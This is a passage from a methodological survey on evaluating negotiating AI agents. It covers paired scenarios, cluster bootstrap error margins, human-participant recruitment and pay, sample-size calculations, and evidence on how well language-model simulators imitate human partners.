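### Paired scenarios and shared difficulty

Some scenarios are worth more than others to any negotiator, so an agent that happens to draw more of the valuable ones will look better even if it negotiates no better than the others. Giving every agent the same scenarios and averaging the differences between agents within each scenario removes this source of noise.

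Pairing gave a more precise estimate of how much training changed the score of Tabacof and Joglekar's largest seller. Its scores before and after training at the shared rate each had a margin of about ±0.024. The difference between them was 0.078, with a margin of ±0.014 when paired, compared with about ±0.034 if the scores were treated as independent. Without pairing, the same precision would take nearly six times as many negotiations.

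Tabacof and Joglekar ran 1,152 negotiations per seller but used only 64 random seeds, the numbers from which a program generates scenarios, so 18 negotiations shared each seed. Those 18 don't count as separate pieces of evidence, because several may go well together if their seed produces private values that are easy to reconcile.

A standard approximation for the number of independent observations is

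$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $N$ is the number of negotiations, $m$ is the number that share a seed and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With $N=1{,}152$, $m=18$ and a correlation of 0.1, the negotiations are worth about 427 independent ones. If negotiations from the same seed always had identical results, they would be worth only 64.

Tabacof and Joglekar used a cluster bootstrap to allow for this without estimating $\rho$. They drew 64 seeds at random, allowing repeats, took all 18 negotiations for each seed drawn, and calculated the average. They did this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages gives the margin of error.

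Tests with people raise the same issue when one person meets several agents. Kwon and colleagues' study produced 505 negotiations but involved only 101 people, and a tough bargainer is tough on every agent. Comparing agents within each person takes advantage of this consistency, just as paired scenarios do. But someone who has just dealt with a stubborn agent may treat the next one more harshly. Randomizing the order spreads that effect across the agents without removing it.

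Neither method covers differences between training runs. If one run happens to produce a greedier agent than another run with the same training setup, testing only one agent in more negotiations won't reveal the difference.

### Setting up a test with people

Whether the data is usable can depend on where participants are recruited. Chawla and colleagues first recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the crowdwork website that Lewis and colleagues had used, but had severe quality problems despite strict entry requirements and checks. They moved to Prolific and admitted only people with at least 500 earlier submissions and an approval rating of at least 90%. They caution that their results may not carry over to people from other cultures.

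Participants should be paid in a way that gives them a reason to care about points. Chawla and colleagues held a lottery with fifteen $10 prizes, which works out to about 26 cents for each of the 583 conversations they report. A participant who walked away from a poor deal therefore gave up a few cents at most. Paying a fixed amount per point would show participants how much they lose by not reaching a deal, although the ultimatum-game results suggest that some people would still refuse unfair terms at high stakes.

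Researchers must also decide what to tell participants about their partner. Lewis and colleagues told them the partner was a person, while Bakhtin and colleagues told them that one player was an agent without saying which. Including some human partners, as He and colleagues did, also shows how often negotiations between two people fail under the same conditions.

People may bargain differently with a partner they know is a machine, so test participants should be told the same thing about their partner as the system's eventual users. Chawla and colleagues recommend that designers tell users when they are dealing with an automated system and what it is trying to achieve. Results from people who believed they faced a person may not carry over to a system that follows this recommendation.

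Evaluators should count walkaways as zero in the main result and list the value of agreed deals separately. Before the test begins, they should set a rule for resolving unclear endings, such as the mismatched entries in Chawla and colleagues' study. Whoever resolves them should not know which agent took part, because a generous reading of one agent's failures could change the ranking.

Evaluations should report ratings alongside scores because the two can disagree, as they did for Kwon and colleagues. In their survey, they asked participants separately how well the agent had done for itself, how fair it was, and whether they would want it to represent them. Separate questions make such disagreements easier to interpret than a single overall rating does.

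### How many conversations are enough

Suppose a new training method cuts walkaways from 20% to 10%. A test with few conversations could easily miss the improvement. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80%. At the usual 5% significance level, each agent then needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

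conversations, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two walkaway rates. For 20% and 10%, this is $7.85\times(0.16+0.09)/0.01\approx 196$, or about 200 conversations per agent.

Chawla and colleagues had about 100 negotiations per agent, and their standard and hard-trained agents had walkaway rates close to these. A study of that size has only about a 50% chance of detecting such a difference.

The formula for average scores is similar, but uses the variance of each agent's scores in place of $p(1-p)$. The last two rows of the table use the variances implied by Chawla and colleagues' standard errors for the same two agents.

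| Difference to detect | Conversations per agent |
|---|---|
| Walkaways, 30% against 10% | 60 |
| Walkaways, 20% against 10% | 200 |
| Walkaways, 20% against 15% | 900 |
| Agent's average score, 1 point | 180 |
| Agent's average score, 0.32 points | 1,700 |

The two agents' own scores differed by 0.32 points, so the study was far too small to show which earned more for its user. These figures hold only if each conversation involved a different person and only one comparison was planned. There are fifteen possible pairwise comparisons among six agents, and testing them all at the 5% level would often produce at least one false difference.

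### Language models in place of people

These sample sizes are a reason to let a language model play the human. The most thorough recent check of that substitution comes from customer service, where there is no bargaining over price. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators, using the same agent and the same 165 airline and retail tasks. A language model normally plays the customer in these tasks.

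Zhou and colleagues' index runs from 0 to 100 and averages six components: four kinds of behaviour, the agent's success rate and the ratings given afterwards. The index was 92.7 when they compared groups of people with one another, and 76.0 for the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1. Simulated customers were too cooperative, too alike and too quick to give out information. When the agent made a mistake, they changed course without objecting, whereas people pushed back. A negotiating partner with these habits would probably be easy to badger.

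The index may even flatter the simulators. For each behaviour, it compares an average for simulated customers, $M$, with an average for people, $H$:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

If people complained in 20% of their messages and a simulator in 10%, the similarity score would be 67. But a simulator could score 100 by making every customer mildly annoyed, even though most real customers stay calm and a few are furious. The furious customers matter to a negotiator because they are the most likely to walk out.

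Simulated customers matched real ones more closely in task outcomes than in behaviour. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success rates with each kind of customer. The rates typically differed by about 10 percentage points for the best simulator on this measure and 17 for GPT-5.1, compared with 8 between groups of people. The simulated customers' ratings of the agent were less reliable. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human-like the agent seemed by 55%, and the agent's overall score by 18% of the rating scale.

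More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people in this study, though newer models may be. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly higher than GPT-5.1, and the four models specially trained to imitate users or human-like behaviour scored between 47 and 67. The people in the study were acting out assigned roles, so customers with their own money at stake could differ from the simulators even more.

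Direct comparisons of people and language models in bargaining mostly involve older, smaller models. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), buyers and sellers negotiated a price, and the seller's minimum was $225,000. People opened near $230,000, the midpoint of the range acceptable to both sides, and settled there. Language-model buyers opened at the seller's minimum, and GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini tended to settle near it whichever side they played. *LLM Rationalis?* treats this as a failure to assert value, which fits the sellers but not the buyers, for whom $225,000 is the best possible price. Some model sellers had revealed their minimum early, against instructions, which may have helped the buyers.

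But the models varied widely in how rigid they were. On the paper's rigidity index, people scored between 0.64 and 0.72, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.74 as a seller. Switching simulated partners could therefore change an agent's result as much as changing its training.

A simulated partner can also accept tactics that people would probably resist. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) describes a GPT-4o-mini buyer that offered $350 and received a counter-offer of $375. The buyer then lowered its offer, when a person would normally raise it, and the seller, played by Gemini 1.5 Pro, still made a deal. The paper argues that such moves would stall with a human seller, but it bases this on ordinary bargaining habits, not on a test with people.

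In Diplomacy, models and people also differ in what they say when negotiating. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* compared three models with people over 1,000 negotiation phases and found substantial gaps in their use of eight tactics. The largest model, with 24 billion parameters, came closest to people. A language model labelled the tactics, so some of the measured gap could come from how it labelled them.

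A simulator can help researchers choose between agents if it ranks them correctly, even if its agreement rates don't match those with people. For example, a simulator that overstated every agent's agreement rate by 20 percentage points would still rank them correctly. Facebook's imitation model overstated the four agents' agreement rates by 23 percentage points on average, but it also ranked them incorrectly. The agent with the highest agreement rate in simulation had the lowest with people. Kwon and colleagues' simulated expert did better, since the agents' relative results with it were similar to those with people. Before relying on a simulated partner, researchers can check it the same way on a few agents whose results with people they already know.
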